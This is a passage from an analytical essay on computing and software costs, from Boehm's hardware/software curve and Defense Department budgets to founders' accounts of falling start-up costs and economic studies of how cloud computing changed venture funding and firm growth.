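Weapons programmes showed a similar difference. Asch and colleagues interviewed the managers of 14 Army and Air Force systems. Software was often a major part of the effort and cost of ground-based systems, but in aircraft electronics, hardware caused more of the delays and overruns than software did. This pattern fits Cragon's argument, since the same program can go into every aircraft of a type, while a command centre may be the only one of its kind. The evidence is weak, however, because the team asked every project for detailed software costs and generally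 could not get them.

Boehm and Sullivan wrote in *Software Economics* (1999) that the centre of innovation had moved from large government defence projects to the commercial sector. Much commercial software sells in many copies, so Boehm's curve is a poor guide to its costs. But Cragon's argument does not cover all commercial software. For example, a bank that writes an accounts system for its own computers is in or near the first row of the table.

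### The Defense Department's whole computing bill

Boehm's chart has only two categories, hardware and software, but a computing department also pays people to run the machines and enter the data. Fisher estimated the Defense Department's entire bill for the 1973 financial year, including computers in weapons. Asch and colleagues give his results:

| | Spending, 1973 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
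| Software | $2.9–3.6 billion | 45% |
| Hardware | $1.0–1.4 billion | 16% |
| Operation, data entry, support and supplies | $2.3–3.3 billion | 38% |

Software's share is 74 percent if the last row is excluded, almost exactly what Boehm's examples and curve suggest for the early 1970s. Including that row lowers the share to less than half. Both figures are reasonable, but only the second describes what the department spent on computing.

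Fisher's figures do not independently confirm Boehm's, because for computers in weapons Fisher used industry proportions taken from the CCIP-85 authors. He wrote that these were "not necessarily correct, but we have no better figures." From records, he could document $1.5 billion of spending, or $2.3 billion with staff overheads, out of a total of $6.2 billion to $8.3 billion.

Another official estimate seems to conflict with Fisher's. The U.S. Comptroller General's *Acquisition and Use of Software Products for Automatic Data Processing Systems* (1971) put software spending by all federal agencies at $2 billion to $3 billion a year, no more than Fisher's figure for the Defense Department alone. The most likely explanation is that Fisher included $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion for computers, mostly in weapons, that were missing from the government's inventory.

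The inventory also allowed Fisher to compare reported spending in 1968 and 1973, which is better evidence of a trend than a single year's estimate. The number of computer systems rose 28 percent, while spending on renting and buying equipment fell 8 percent. The total salary bill did not change, and payments for contract services rose 54 percent. Machines were therefore becoming a smaller part of the bill, as Boehm said. The change was gradual, however, and much of the extra money went to outside contractors instead of the department's own staff. (Fewer systems reported their costs in 1973, so the real fall in equipment spending was probably smaller.)

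### Company budgets

Butler Cox Foundation's *Trends in Data Processing Costs* (1980) set out to explain why private companies' spending on computing kept rising while computers kept getting cheaper. Managers had noticed both trends. The Foundation, a research group for large European organisations, rarely met an organisation that claimed to have held its total spending steady, even among those that had cut their computing staff.

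The report's main source of analysed data was Montgomery Phister's *Data Processing Technology and Economics*, a large compilation of mostly American figures. The report divides costs into five categories: processors and memory, storage, other equipment, services and facilities, and personnel. Personnel includes operators and data-entry staff as well as programmers. Services and facilities combines purchased software and outside computing services with buildings, maintenance and supplies.

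Neither of these headings corresponds to "software" in Boehm's chart. A company's personnel costs could rise because it hired typists to enter data, even if it produced the same amount of software. If it bought programs, its software spending could rise without any change in personnel.

The data were also rough. The Foundation warned that independent sources rarely agreed to within about 20 percent. If a company spent equal amounts on machines and staff, a source that overstated the first by 20 percent and understated the second by 20 percent would show a 60 to 40 split. Surveys this rough could detect a change as large as the one in Boehm's curve, but a shift of a few percentage points between two surveys is almost no evidence of a real change.

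The market research firm INPUT surveyed company computing budgets for 1976 and 1977 and divided each industry's spending into equipment, outside services and in-house personnel. These categories show how much companies spent on their own staff, but not how much they spent on software, which can come from either staff or outside suppliers.

### Spending on software and spending on staff

Software spending and personnel spending differed greatly even in the early 1970s, when organisations wrote much of their own software. Fisher estimated that software took 45 percent of the Defense Department's computing costs and personnel about 70 percent. Personnel took the larger share because staff spent only about a third of their time on software. They spent another third operating the machines and the rest on support and data entry. Fisher's software figure also includes outside contracts and some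 of the cost of computers.

Buying software from a supplier separates the two further. Suppose a company has a $3 million computing budget and replaces half of its programmers with a purchased program that costs the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Own programmers | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Own operators | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
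| Purchased software | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
| **Software's share** | 47% | 47% |
| **Staff's share** | 47% | 33% |

The company's spending on software has not changed, but its staff's share has fallen from nearly half to a third. The $400,000 it used to pay its programmers now pays for the supplier's engineers, computers, sales staff and profit. Some human work has moved to the supplier's budget, and some may have disappeared because the supplier can sell the same program to a hundred customers. It is impossible to tell from the buyer's accounts alone how much work moved and how much disappeared.

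A low staff share can therefore mean that a company relies heavily on software engineers employed elsewhere. Contractors' fees may appear under services even when the contractors sit beside the company's own programmers and do the same job. Between 1968 and 1973, the Defense Department's in-house computing work, measured in staff years, fell by 10 percent while its use of contractors grew. Its payroll alone therefore left out part of the computing work it was paying for.

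### Software and computers in the national accounts

National accounts cover the whole economy, so a few unusual military projects can't dominate them as they dominate Boehm's examples. The US accounts treat both computers and software as investment, but they divide spending by type of asset, so comparing the two categories would not give the share of money that goes to engineers.

The accounts record in-house software at its production cost, including pay and overheads, and purchased software at its price, which includes the supplier's profit. Software investment could therefore rise because of more programmers, higher pay, higher overheads or higher supplier profits.

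Figures for computer investment have become harder to interpret since companies began renting computing capacity. The servers they rent should be counted as the cloud supplier's investment, but Byrne and colleagues suspected that the accounts miss many of the machines cloud companies build for themselves. If so, the accounts overstate the shift in investment from computers to software.

Company balance sheets are even less help. Raduchel complained that they leave out software systems, which he considered companies' most important assets, because accountants find them intangible and hard to measure. National accountants avoid that gap by adding up what organisations spend, but spending does not always produce working software. Boehm and Sullivan put worldwide software spending at $800 billion a year in 1999 and cite an estimate that American businesses spent $85 billion on failed projects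 in 1998. An estimate of investment based on programmers' pay includes their pay for work on systems that their employers later abandoned.

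## What founders and investors reported about start-up costs

Budget surveys cover organisations that already have staff and customers. The best-known evidence on the cost of starting a software company from nothing comes from founders and investors describing their own companies. They say the cost fell thirtyfold or a hundredfold within about a decade. But most of these figures are one person's recollection, and some come from people who invest in start-ups for a living.

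### Excite and JotSpot

In a post in June 2005, Joe Kraus wrote that his first company, the search engine Excite, had taken $3 million to get from idea to launch. His second, JotSpot, which hosted web pages that colleagues could edit together, had taken $100,000. *Entrepreneurial Peak-Time* (2005), by the blogger The Jenius, reproduces the whole post.

Kraus gave four reasons for the difference. Hardware had become 100 times cheaper in ten years, partly because the free operating system Linux ran on generic machines. Databases, web servers and other basic software had also become free, whereas Excite had to buy a programming tool. Start-ups could hire programmers anywhere in the world, and search advertising let them reach small markets cheaply.

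His hardware figure is plausible. At the rate Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006, computation would become about 470 times cheaper in ten years, while the official index for whole computers implies they would become only six times cheaper. But cheaper hardware can't explain most of the saving unless Excite spent most of its money on hardware. If Excite spent half, JotSpot would still have cost more than $1.5 million after a hundredfold fall in hardware prices. Hardware would explain the whole difference only if it made up about 98 percent of Excite's spending.

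The two sums may also measure different things. Kraus told Internetnews.com in an interview (*Joe Kraus, CEO, JotSpot*, 2005) that Excite's investors had paid in three instalments of $0.5 million, $1 million and $1.5 million. These add up to $3 million, so his figure for Excite may be the money it raised. His figure for JotSpot leaves out most of what that company raised. David (2005) pointed out in *Entrepreneurs, angels, and the cost of launch*, a reply on the blog of the software company 37signals, that JotSpot was running on $5.2 million of venture capital.

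Pay is the other difficulty. glinden (2006), the founder of the news site Findory, estimated the full cost of an employee at about $10,000 to $15,000 a month, or $4,000 to $6,000 at a third of the normal salary. At the full rate, $100,000 pays for one person for seven to ten months. JotSpot had 14 employees by October 2005, who would have cost at least $56,000 a month even at a third of normal pay.

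Ross Mayfield, whose company Socialtext sold a similar product, commented under David's post that his team had spent $5,000 "and a lot of sweat" to do what Kraus did for $100,000. Socialtext had four founders and found its first customers within two months. If all four worked full time, their labour at glinden's full rate would have been worth $80,000 to $120,000, roughly what Kraus spent. Unpaid work could therefore explain much of the apparent twentyfold difference in the two companies' costs.

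Excite and JotSpot were also different products, so Kraus's figures don't show how the cost of a single product changed over time. A search engine has to copy and index a large part of the web before it is useful, whereas a company that hosts its customers' pages can start with a few machines.

### How much of the saving was computing

Paul Graham, a programmer who later became an investor, had a start-up called Viaweb that made software for online shops. Graham (2005) listed its three main expenses in 1995 and wrote that by 2005 a start-up could get all of them for free.

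| | Cost in 1995 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| A public relations firm to promote the launch | $30,000 | 79% |
| Software for secure connections | $5,000 | 13% |
| A server | $3,000 | 8% |

By this account, cheaper machines made up 8 percent of the saving and free software another 13 percent. Nearly all the rest came from the web, where a good product could spread by word of mouth.

Graham's fourth cause, better programming languages, could have saved far more than the other three together because it reduced labour. He wrote that one or two people using Python or Ruby could do work that had taken ten programmers in C++. At glinden's rates, eight fewer programmers would save $80,000 to $120,000 a month. This is Graham's impression, not a measurement, but the saving would still be the largest if he were even half right.

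Some of that saving still depended on cheap computing. Programs in Python and Ruby usually run much more slowly than programs in C++, and a company can accept this only if machine time costs little. The 8 percent is therefore computing's direct share of the saving, and its full contribution was larger. (How much larger is hard to say, since the languages would have been some help to programmers at any price of hardware.)

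### Loudcloud's $150,000 a month

Marc Andreessen co-founded Loudcloud, which ran websites for other companies, and later a venture capital firm. Andreessen (2011) wrote in *Why Software Is Eating the World* that a basic internet application cost a Loudcloud customer about $150,000 a month to run in 2000, but by 2011 the same application cost about $1,500 a month on Amazon's cloud.

Loudcloud's figures roughly support the first number. The company had revenue of $1.9 million in the six months to July 2000, according to Salon's *Loudcloud’s silver lining* (2000), and $15.5 million in the full year to January 2001, according to Loudcloud's *Form 10-K* (2001). Revenue therefore averaged about $2.3 million a month in the second half of that year. Computerworld's *Andreessen Targets 'Fundamental Breakdown'* reports that Loudcloud had signed up 30 customers by its first anniversary in September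 2000. If all of them were paying, the average bill was about $75,000 a month. If only half were, it was about $150,000.

Loudcloud's price is hard to compare with $1,500 a month at Amazon because the two bought different services. Loudcloud's price covered machines, software and networks, along with the staff who installed, monitored and expanded them. The company guaranteed that sites would stay up, kept five copies of each customer's database, and served companies such as Ford and Fannie Mae. At Amazon's 2009 price of 10 cents an hour, $1,500 a month rented about 20 basic machines, which customers had to set up and maintain themselves.

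A customer who hired one administrator to do that, at glinden's full rate, would have paid a total of $11,500 to $16,500 a month. That is still only about a tenth of Loudcloud's price, though no longer a hundredth, and most of it is the administrator's pay.

A hundredfold fall in cost over eleven years is a decline of 34 percent a year, slower than the 46 percent that Nordhaus found for computation between 1995 and 2006. Cheaper machines could therefore explain Andreessen's whole comparison if Loudcloud had sold only machines. Loudcloud also charged far less than it spent on its services. It spent $58.1 million providing them that year, almost four times its revenue, although part of this paid for capacity it hoped to fill later.

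Andreessen gave a different breakdown in 2014, which Justin Fox quoted in a column in the Bangor Daily News. Ten years earlier, Andreessen said, an internet company probably needed $20 million to get started, with $5 million each for routers, servers, database software and a deal with Yahoo to bring in customers. By 2014, he said, some companies could serve millions of people for less than $1 million. His list leaves out staff. The date is also doubtful, because JotSpot was getting started on generic machines and free software around 2004. The $20 million figure fits the late-1990s boom better, but even for those years Brajeshwar (2006), in *How to build a bulletproof startup?*, quotes a magazine estimate of only about $10 million for a typical venture-funded company.

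### Zagat's servers

The restaurant guide Zagat is another common example of high start-up costs. Stephen Forte wrote on the blog of the software company Telerik that Zagat had raised $36 million in 1999 to get from an idea to paying customers. SSW TV's *Stephen Forte* lists him as Zagat's chief technology officer, not its founder. The Los Angeles Times' *Zagat to Get Web-Venture Investment* and Milliot's *Zagat Survey Has Record Year* (2001) both put the funding at $31 million.

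Zagat was an established publisher rather than a start-up, and its three New York titles alone sold more than a million copies in 2000. Milliot reports that the company used the new money to hire salespeople, improve its database and try out new media, and that it grew by 90 employees that year to 130. At glinden's full rate, 90 employees would cost $11 million to $16 million a year, between a third and a half of the funding.

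Forte spent "well over a million dollars" on servers and network equipment. Even if the total was $3 million, that is about a tenth of what Zagat raised. With free servers, Zagat would still have had to raise $28 million for the same plan.

Forte regretted buying his servers so early. He bought enough for the crowds he expected at mealtimes and after Super Bowl advertisements, but the site took several months to grow from 100 simultaneous users to 5,000. Zagat didn't need more servers for a year. If he had rented machines, he could have started with a few thousand dollars and paid more as visitors arrived.

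In *Entrepreneurship “In the Cloud”*, Andreessen (2010) reported that almost all the internet start-ups his firm saw were renting computing capacity, and he loosely estimated that about 96 percent of them rented it from Amazon. He said their first round of fundraising was much smaller as a result.

Renting servers can't explain all of the fall in Forte's start-up costs. He started another company in 2002 for $300,000, four years before Amazon began renting out servers, and a third in 2007 for $100,000. Nearly all of the fall from Zagat's $31 million therefore came before cloud computing, and much of it must have been because his later plans were smaller.

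Russ McGuire started internet companies in 1995 and 2001. According to his figures, quoted in *Exponential decline and fall* (Bates, 2008), he paid $20,000 for a server and $1,000 a month for a connection in 1995, and $2,000 and $100 a month in 2001. He bought his own machines both times, and his first-year bill for the server and connection fell from $32,000 to $3,200.

### Graham's prediction that start-ups would multiply

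Graham argued in *The Future of Web Startups (Original Version)* (2007) that many more people can start companies when doing so costs little. He compared start-ups to computers, which were rare while engineers built them one at a time and became common once they were cheap. Founders had needed investors' permission because they needed investors' money. A founder who could launch a product on a few tens of thousands of dollars mainly needed courage, and could approach investors later with a working company instead of a plan. Graham expected "orders of magnitudes more" web start-ups.

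Graham's investment firm, Y Combinator, was then getting about 1,000 applications a year, and he wondered how it would handle 10,000. Applications to one firm are a poor test of his prediction, because they also rise as the firm becomes better known.

Seven years later, *12 Things I Learned From Marc Andreessen* (Griffin and Andreessen, 2014) put the number of new technology companies that wanted venture capital at about 4,000 a year. This is an investor's round number, with no earlier count on the same basis to compare it with. It also leaves out companies so cheap to run that they never look for venture capital, which are the most relevant to Graham's argument.

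Fox noted that entrepreneurial activity across the US economy appeared to be declining, which appears to conflict with Graham's prediction. But web start-ups are a small part of all new businesses, so their number could have grown many times over while the total fell. Fox also suggested that companies with hardly any staff or spending might not show up in economic statistics. Graham's prediction could well be right, but neither figure confirms it.

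Andreessen's examples of cheap start-ups in 2014 were teams of "four kids and their laptops" with as many as five million users, but he named no companies and gave no revenue figures. Similarly, stories about tiny teams building companies with AI tools do not show that a business can now run on less money unless revenue and headcount are documented. A company with a small payroll may also have a large bill for AI.

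### Whether salaries absorbed the saving

In *The Myth of Start Up Costs*, Rob Thomas accepted that a company's first year had become much cheaper, but he thought the cost of getting a company to a sale or stock market listing had not fallen over 10 to 20 years and might have risen a little. He attributed this to employees, who used to join start-ups for shares that might become valuable but now expected salaries and benefits like those at the largest companies.

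The sums make this believable. Raising ten people from a third of normal pay to full pay adds $60,000 to $90,000 a month at glinden's rates, or about $0.7 million to $1.1 million a year. In little more than a year, the extra pay would equal the million dollars Forte spent on servers. Simon Willison (2013), in *What is the inital costs for a tech startup?*, put hosting at about $40 a month and wrote that costs became serious only when a company needed many servers or began paying salaries. Andreessen complained in 2011 that every company he worked with was "absolutely starved for talent".

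Companies may also have needed more work from their programmers. A reader working on a start-up replied to Bates that customers had expected little of a website in the mid-1990s but now expected a great deal, so he spent his hardware savings on software development. Competition would also add to the work because, as Graham pointed out, when starting a company gets easier, it gets easier for competitors too.

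Thomas admitted that some of his data were anecdotal, but figures for investment rounds give him some support. The Register's *Empires built on free code aren't cheap* (2010) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which the average seed deal, an early investment in a new company, had risen to $5.4 million from $4.0 million in the last quarter of 2009. That is more than the $3 million Excite raised, or a little over $4 million in 2010 prices.

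But rounds can grow because investors have more money, even if building a company costs less. The Register pointed out that venture capitalists had raised enormous funds and had to invest them. Graham had made the same complaint in 2005, when one investor told him that a start-up would accept only about half a million dollars and that he might have to give some of his fund back. The rise The Register reported also covers a few months at most, and a survey from 2010 can't show what happened in the sixteen years since. For those later years, the claim that salaries absorbed the saving is plausible but unproven.

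Forte accepted that a successful company might still spend as much as Zagat did, but over several years. Thomas would then be right about the total, but the cost of experimentation could still have fallen greatly. Suppose an investor backs ten companies, and only one has a product that people want. If each needs $10 million before anyone can tell, the investor spends $100 million. If $500,000 is enough to tell, the ten trials cost $5 million and the successful company then needs another $9.5 million, for a total of $14.5 million. Economists have since looked for this change in venture funding after 2006.

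The successful company costs $10 million either way, so the whole $85.5 million saving comes from the nine that fail. Their founders are much less likely than Kraus or Graham to publish what they spent.

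## What studies of cloud computing's arrival found

*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines how start-up funding changed after Amazon began renting out computers in 2006. It uses a venture capital database that records failed companies as well as successful ones. In the industries that stood to gain most from rented computing, first investments became about 20 percent smaller, and the number of companies receiving one nearly doubled. But the total that surviving companies had raised after three years did not fall.

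### Amazon's launch as a natural experiment

Many things changed for start-ups between 2002 and 2010, so a simple comparison of those years can't isolate the effect of rented computing. Economists therefore look for a natural experiment, an event that affects some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing.

Amazon's launch of cloud services comes close to a natural experiment. The company began renting out storage in the spring of 2006 and computing that autumn. It had developed the technology mainly to run its own business, and Ewens and colleagues argue that neither founders nor investors expected the launch, so they could not have changed their plans in advance.

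Companies could already rent computing before 2006, as Loudcloud's customers did, but not in small amounts that grew with demand.

The launch also made little difference to many start-ups. A company developing a cancer drug spends its money on laboratories and patients, so cheap web servers hardly help it. If funding for drug companies and web companies followed similar paths until 2006 and then diverged, rented computing is a plausible cause of the divergence.

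### Which start-ups could use the cloud

Ewens and colleagues took the first early-stage venture investment in each of 8,961 American companies between 2002 and 2010. The median investment was $2.3 million and the average $4.4 million. By the end of 2015, 51 percent of the companies had failed. (Two of the three authors advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, a fund that supplied some of the data.)

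The database assigns every company to an industry segment. The authors classified eight segments as affected by the launch: software, consumer information services, business support services, financial services, media, medical software, retailers and travel. They classified the other 19 as unaffected, including drugs, medical devices, semiconductors and energy.

To check this sorting, they searched the companies' descriptions for the words "online", "e-commerce", "hosting" and "web". Among companies funded before 2006, at least one of these words appeared for 53 percent of those in consumer information services and for no more than 3 percent of those in any unaffected segment.

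Sorting by segment avoids comparing companies that chose Amazon with companies that did not. Those two groups might differ in other ways, such as how careful their founders were with money. But the affected group then includes many companies with little use for the service. Only 7 percent of companies in the software segment had one of the four words in their descriptions, and that segment made up more than half of the affected group before 2006. So the results probably understate what happened to companies that rented from Amazon.

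The rest of the method is a comparison of two changes, which economists call difference-in-differences. It's easiest to see with the number of companies that received a first investment:

| | 2002–05, per year | 2006–10, per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected segments | about 375 | over 700 | about +90% |
| Unaffected segments | about 350 | about 450 | about +30% |

If the affected segments had also grown by 30 percent, investors would have funded about 490 companies a year in them. They actually funded more than 200 above that number each year, and this difference is the estimated effect of Amazon's launch. The estimate assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the launch.

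### Smaller first rounds and unchanged totals

Compared with those in unaffected segments, first investments in the segments affected by cloud computing shrank by 15 to 27 percent, or $670,000 to $1.3 million, depending on the controls used. Small, medium and large investments all shrank. Part of the fall came from new investors who invested smaller amounts, but deals by the same investor also shrank by about 14 percent.

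These are much smaller changes than the twentyfold and hundredfold savings that founders and investors described. Some of the gap arises because the figures include companies that had no use for Amazon. The starting date also matters, because free software and cheap generic servers had already cut costs by 2002. A first investment also paid for things other than servers, as at Zagat.

The saving was also temporary. Among companies that survived at least three years, those in affected segments had raised about 20 percent less one year after their first investment than the comparison implies. The gap was 10 percent after two years, and there was no difference from the third year to the fifth. This supports Thomas's view that starting a company became cheaper but building it up did not, at least for companies first funded by 2010.

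Although companies became cheaper to start, the total going into first rounds in the affected segments must have risen by roughly half, because investors funded nearly twice as many companies and first investments were only about a fifth smaller.

### What a cheaper trial is worth

Investors fund start-ups in stages because they are bad at predicting which will succeed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, cite a study of a successful venture capital firm whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. The scores' correlation with the companies' eventual performance was only 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction.

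Suppose an investor has $5 million. A typical project needs $1 million for a trial and another $4 million to finish. In the trial, the founders build a first version and see whether anyone wants it. A successful company is worth $20 million, and a failed one is worth nothing. One trial in ten looks promising. Half of the promising projects succeed, and none of the others do, so the overall chance of success is 5 percent.

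| What the investor does | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Commits $5 million to one project, whatever the trial shows | −$4.0 million |
| Pays $1 million for a trial and continues only if it looks promising | −$0.4 million |
| Pays $100,000 for the same trial and continues only if it looks promising | +$0.5 million |
| Runs ten trials at $100,000 each and finishes one promising project, if there is one | +$2.9 million |

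The option to stop is worth $3.6 million in this example, because nine times out of ten it saves the investor from spending $4 million on a project that would fail. Even with that option, the project is not worth starting with a $1 million trial, but it is with a $100,000 one. At the lower price, the investor can run ten trials and still afford to finish one project. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten will look promising.

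Nearly all of this gain remains even if the project's total cost doesn't fall. Suppose the founders still need $900,000 of servers, but can wait to buy them until the trial has succeeded. The average gain on a $100,000 trial then drops only from $500,000 to $410,000, because nine times out of ten the trial fails and they never buy the servers. Stopping after the trial now saves $4.9 million instead of $4 million, so the option to stop is worth more. Renting from Amazon let start-ups delay their spending like this, which would explain why first funding rounds shrank while total funding didn't.

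In Ewens and colleagues' model, a trial is worth paying for if

p₁ × (pₛV − Y) > X

where *X* is the cost of the trial, *p₁* the chance that it looks promising, *pₛ* the chance that a promising project succeeds, *V* the value of a success and *Y* the cost of finishing. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × (0.5 × $20 million − $4 million), or $600,000. An investor should therefore pay up to $600,000 for the trial.

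A cheap trial doesn't help an investor if its result is a poor predictor of the final outcome. Suppose a promising result raised the chance of success only from 5 to 10 percent. Finishing the project would then cost $4 million for an average return of $2 million. The investor would abandon the project whatever the result, so the trial would have no value even if it were free.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think cancer treatments and new energy technologies attract relatively little private money partly because learning whether they work takes years and costs a lot. When testing ideas becomes cheaper in some fields, investors with limited funds may also move towards those fields, regardless of what society needs most. The share of first investments going to segments affected by cloud computing rose after 2006, from about 52 to 61 percent. But the number of companies funded in other segments also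 grew, and Ewens and colleagues found no sign that funds specialising in those other segments raised less money.

Cheap computing can sometimes help in these harder fields. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give the example of nuclear power, where a test reactor can cost $4 billion. Engineers can now simulate a reactor, so investors can learn something about a new design long before anyone builds it. Bill Gates, who backed the nuclear start-up TerraPower, credited supercomputing with the revival of such companies.

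### Long shots or worse companies

In the example, the investor needs at least a one-in-six chance of a promising result when a trial costs $1 million, but only a one-in-sixty chance when it costs $100,000. Cheaper trials therefore make it worth funding companies that will probably fail early but are as valuable as any other if they don't. They also make it worth funding companies that offer less to gain even if the trial goes well.

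Ewens and colleagues separate the two by looking at how much a company's value rises between its first and second investments. A company that passes the trial in the example is worth $6 million before the investor pays to finish it. If it had a one-in-six chance of passing, it was worth $1 million at the start, so its value rises sixfold. If it had a one-in-ten chance, its value rises tenfold. A worse company with the same chance of passing would be worth less at both dates, and the rise would be no larger.

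The table shows how the affected segments changed after 2006, relative to the unaffected ones. Each result compares deals made by the same investor. Established investors are those with at least three investments before 2006. "No clear change" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| | All investors | Established investors |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' average age | −5% | −4% |
| Team includes someone who has founded a company before | −4 points | −5 points |
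| Investor takes a seat on the board | no clear change | −5 points |
| Company gets more funding, is sold or goes public | no clear change | −5 points |
| Company fails by the end of 2015 | no clear change | +5 points |
| Rise in value by the next investment | +22% | +26% |
| Final value per dollar invested, if the company succeeds | no clear change | +43% |

Founders' average age was 40, so a 5 percent fall is about two years. That is a modest change, hardly a takeover by students with laptops. (The text of the paper puts the extra rise in value at 15 to 20 percent, slightly below what its regressions imply.)

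More of the established investors' companies failed, and the successful ones did better, which fits the long-shot explanation well. The evidence is weaker for investors as a whole, because failures did not clearly increase. The valuations are also incomplete. Only 1,066 of the 8,961 companies have a measurable rise in value, because measuring it requires a second investment and a known price for both.

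Ewens and colleagues call the new style of investing "spray and pray", a phrase investors already used. It means putting a little money into many companies, supervising them little and dropping most of them. Young founders got less advice than experienced ones, though they probably need more. The likely reason is that a partner who backs twice as many companies can't sit on all their boards.

An earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013), added that founders dislike being dropped, so some will give up a larger share of their company to an investor who promises to stay. When trials get cheaper, the riskiest projects go to investors who make no such promise, and those who do make it end up with safer companies. This could explain why some people complained that venture capitalists had become reckless and others that they had become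 timid. The later results show that established investors moved towards long shots on average, but some may have moved towards safer companies.

AI tools that write code have since raised the same question about whether cheaper trials bring in good companies. *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) compared ventures whose products were more suited to such tools with those whose products were less suited, before and after the tools spread. The tools led to more first launches and shortened the time to launch, but the number of economically viable new ventures rose only where AI helped people develop the product, not where it could do the whole job.

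### Smartphones, free software, accelerators and the financial crisis

Amazon's launch explains the results only if nothing else affected the same industries at the same time. The financial crisis is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. The number of venture deals fell by 25 percent from 2008 to 2009, but leaving out 2009 made no material difference to the results. A shortage of money should also have hurt expensive fields such as biotechnology and energy more than web companies.

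Smartphones came too late to explain why first funding rounds shrank. The rounds began to shrink in 2006, but Google searches for Apple's App Store took off only in 2008. Ewens and colleagues also left out every company whose description mentioned mobile applications, iPhones or similar technology, and got much the same results.

Open-source software is harder to rule out. Searches for "open source" and for the programming language Python were roughly flat over the period, but interest in Ruby on Rails, a free set of tools for building websites, was already growing quickly two years before Amazon's launch. Search counts are also a crude measure, because a free database can improve greatly without more people searching for "open source". The authors accept that free software may have contributed, and note that it would also have worked by making trials cheaper. Their evidence is therefore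 better on the effects of cheap trials than on how much of the saving came from Amazon.

Accelerators give groups of new start-ups mentoring, and usually a little money, and then present them to investors. Y Combinator, the first, opened in 2005, and hundreds followed. Ewens and colleagues regard them mainly as a response to the change, because they offered young founders the guidance that investors no longer gave. Companies' values rose more after the first investment, whereas they would have risen less if accelerators and other new investors had caused the change by competing for deals and pushing up the price of that investment. But accelerators also introduced young founders to established investors, mostly in the industries that gained from the cloud, so they could account for some of the fall in founders' age.

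The timing also gives the authors' explanation some support. First rounds in the two groups of industries did not drift apart between 2002 and 2005, and second rounds hardly changed after 2006. A steady trend, such as cheaper promotion on the web, should have shown up before the launch. Comparisons of only neighbouring years, 2005 with 2006 and 2006 with 2007, showed no significant effects. The authors take this as a sign that no other shock hit around that time, but each comparison had so little data that it could have missed a real effect.

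### Young American factories

Few companies raise venture capital, so other economists have studied ordinary firms. *Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) uses confidential census records on more than 26,000 American manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. About 41,000 of the 240,000 yearly records come from plants no more than five years old.

The records show how much each plant spent on "data processing and other purchased computer services" and how much computer equipment it owned. The first figure includes cloud computing but also older kinds of outsourcing, advice and training. Young plants spent an average of $20,000 a year on these services and owned equipment worth about $90,000.

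Among young plants, those that spent twice as much on purchased services had about 0.5 percent higher sales, after allowing for staff, materials, equipment and industry. Older plants showed no such difference. For a young plant with average sales of $30 million, $20,000 of extra services went with about $146,000 of extra sales. That difference looks too large to be entirely the effect of the services, and well-run plants may simply buy more of them.

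Jin and McElheran tried several ways of dealing with this problem. Following the same young plants over time gave a slightly larger effect. They also used the share of local businesses that provided data services two years earlier, because nearby suppliers should make a plant more likely to buy. By that method, doubling the spending would raise sales by 32 percent, which isn't believable for a typical plant. Jin and McElheran suggest that the method picks out plants with unusually large gains. Together, the tests make a positive effect likely but leave its size very uncertain.

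Young plants that spent 2.7 times as much on purchased services were also 4.9 percent less likely to close, which would lower the average closure rate from 14.7 to about 14 percent. But young plants that owned 2.7 times as much computer equipment were 4.6 percent more likely to close. Older plants that owned more equipment were less likely to close, and the productivity gain from owned equipment grew until a plant was about 18 to 20 years old.

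This result fits the idea that the option to stop is valuable. Managers of a young plant don't yet know what it will need, and they can cancel a service more easily than they can sell a used server. The benefit was also much larger in industries with unpredictable demand. New plants owned by established companies benefited too, if they were in an industry new to the parent. Those plants could draw on the parent's money, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to be the main explanation.

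Young plants gained from purchased services only after 2009. Web start-ups' first funding rounds began shrinking earlier, but cloud services were not widely considered ready for established businesses until about 2009. This timing is consistent with cloud computing being the cause of the plants' gains, although the data can't separate it from other purchased services.

### British firms near a telephone exchange

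*Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) draws on data on cloud use itself. It follows 8,251 British firms using surveys from 2008, 2013 and 2015. A quarter of the firms were no more than ten years old in 2008.

Growing firms may be more likely to adopt the cloud, so estimating its effect on growth required something that encouraged adoption without otherwise affecting growth. The study used fast broadband, which makes it much easier to send files to a distant data centre. Between 2009 and 2014, about 30 percent of Britain's telephone exchanges received fibre-optic equipment. The available speed fell with distance along the cable, from 80 megabits a second at 200 metres to 17 at 2,000 metres. Most exchanges were built long before cloud computing was conceived, and the study excluded firms that were founded after 2008 or moved.

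DeStefano and colleagues found that getting fibre raised the chance that a firm used the cloud by about 10 percentage points, and that each kilometre from the exchange reduced it by about 3 points. Using only the differences in adoption that came from fibre and distance, they estimated that the cloud raised young firms' employment by 14.3 percent a year and their sales by 15.9 percent a year. Older firms had no clear gain in either, though their sales per worker rose.

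The estimate implies that, over seven years, a young firm using the cloud would grow to have about 2.6 times as many employees as it would have had without it. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 4.7 times. A simple comparison of firms that did and didn't use the cloud gives 1.4 times. Most of these firms were small, averaging fewer than 20 employees, so even a large percentage increase could mean only a few extra people.

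Fast broadband might also have helped firms in other ways. The authors found little sign that it affected online sales, the use of PCs or several other technologies, and firms more than a kilometre from an exchange did not grow faster after the exchange got fibre. These results make such effects less likely, but the authors could not test every use of a fast connection. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024) instead uses lightning, which damages equipment and interrupts broadband, to predict which firms adopt the cloud. This approach has a similar weakness, since a firm whose connection keeps failing may lose business for reasons unrelated to the cloud.

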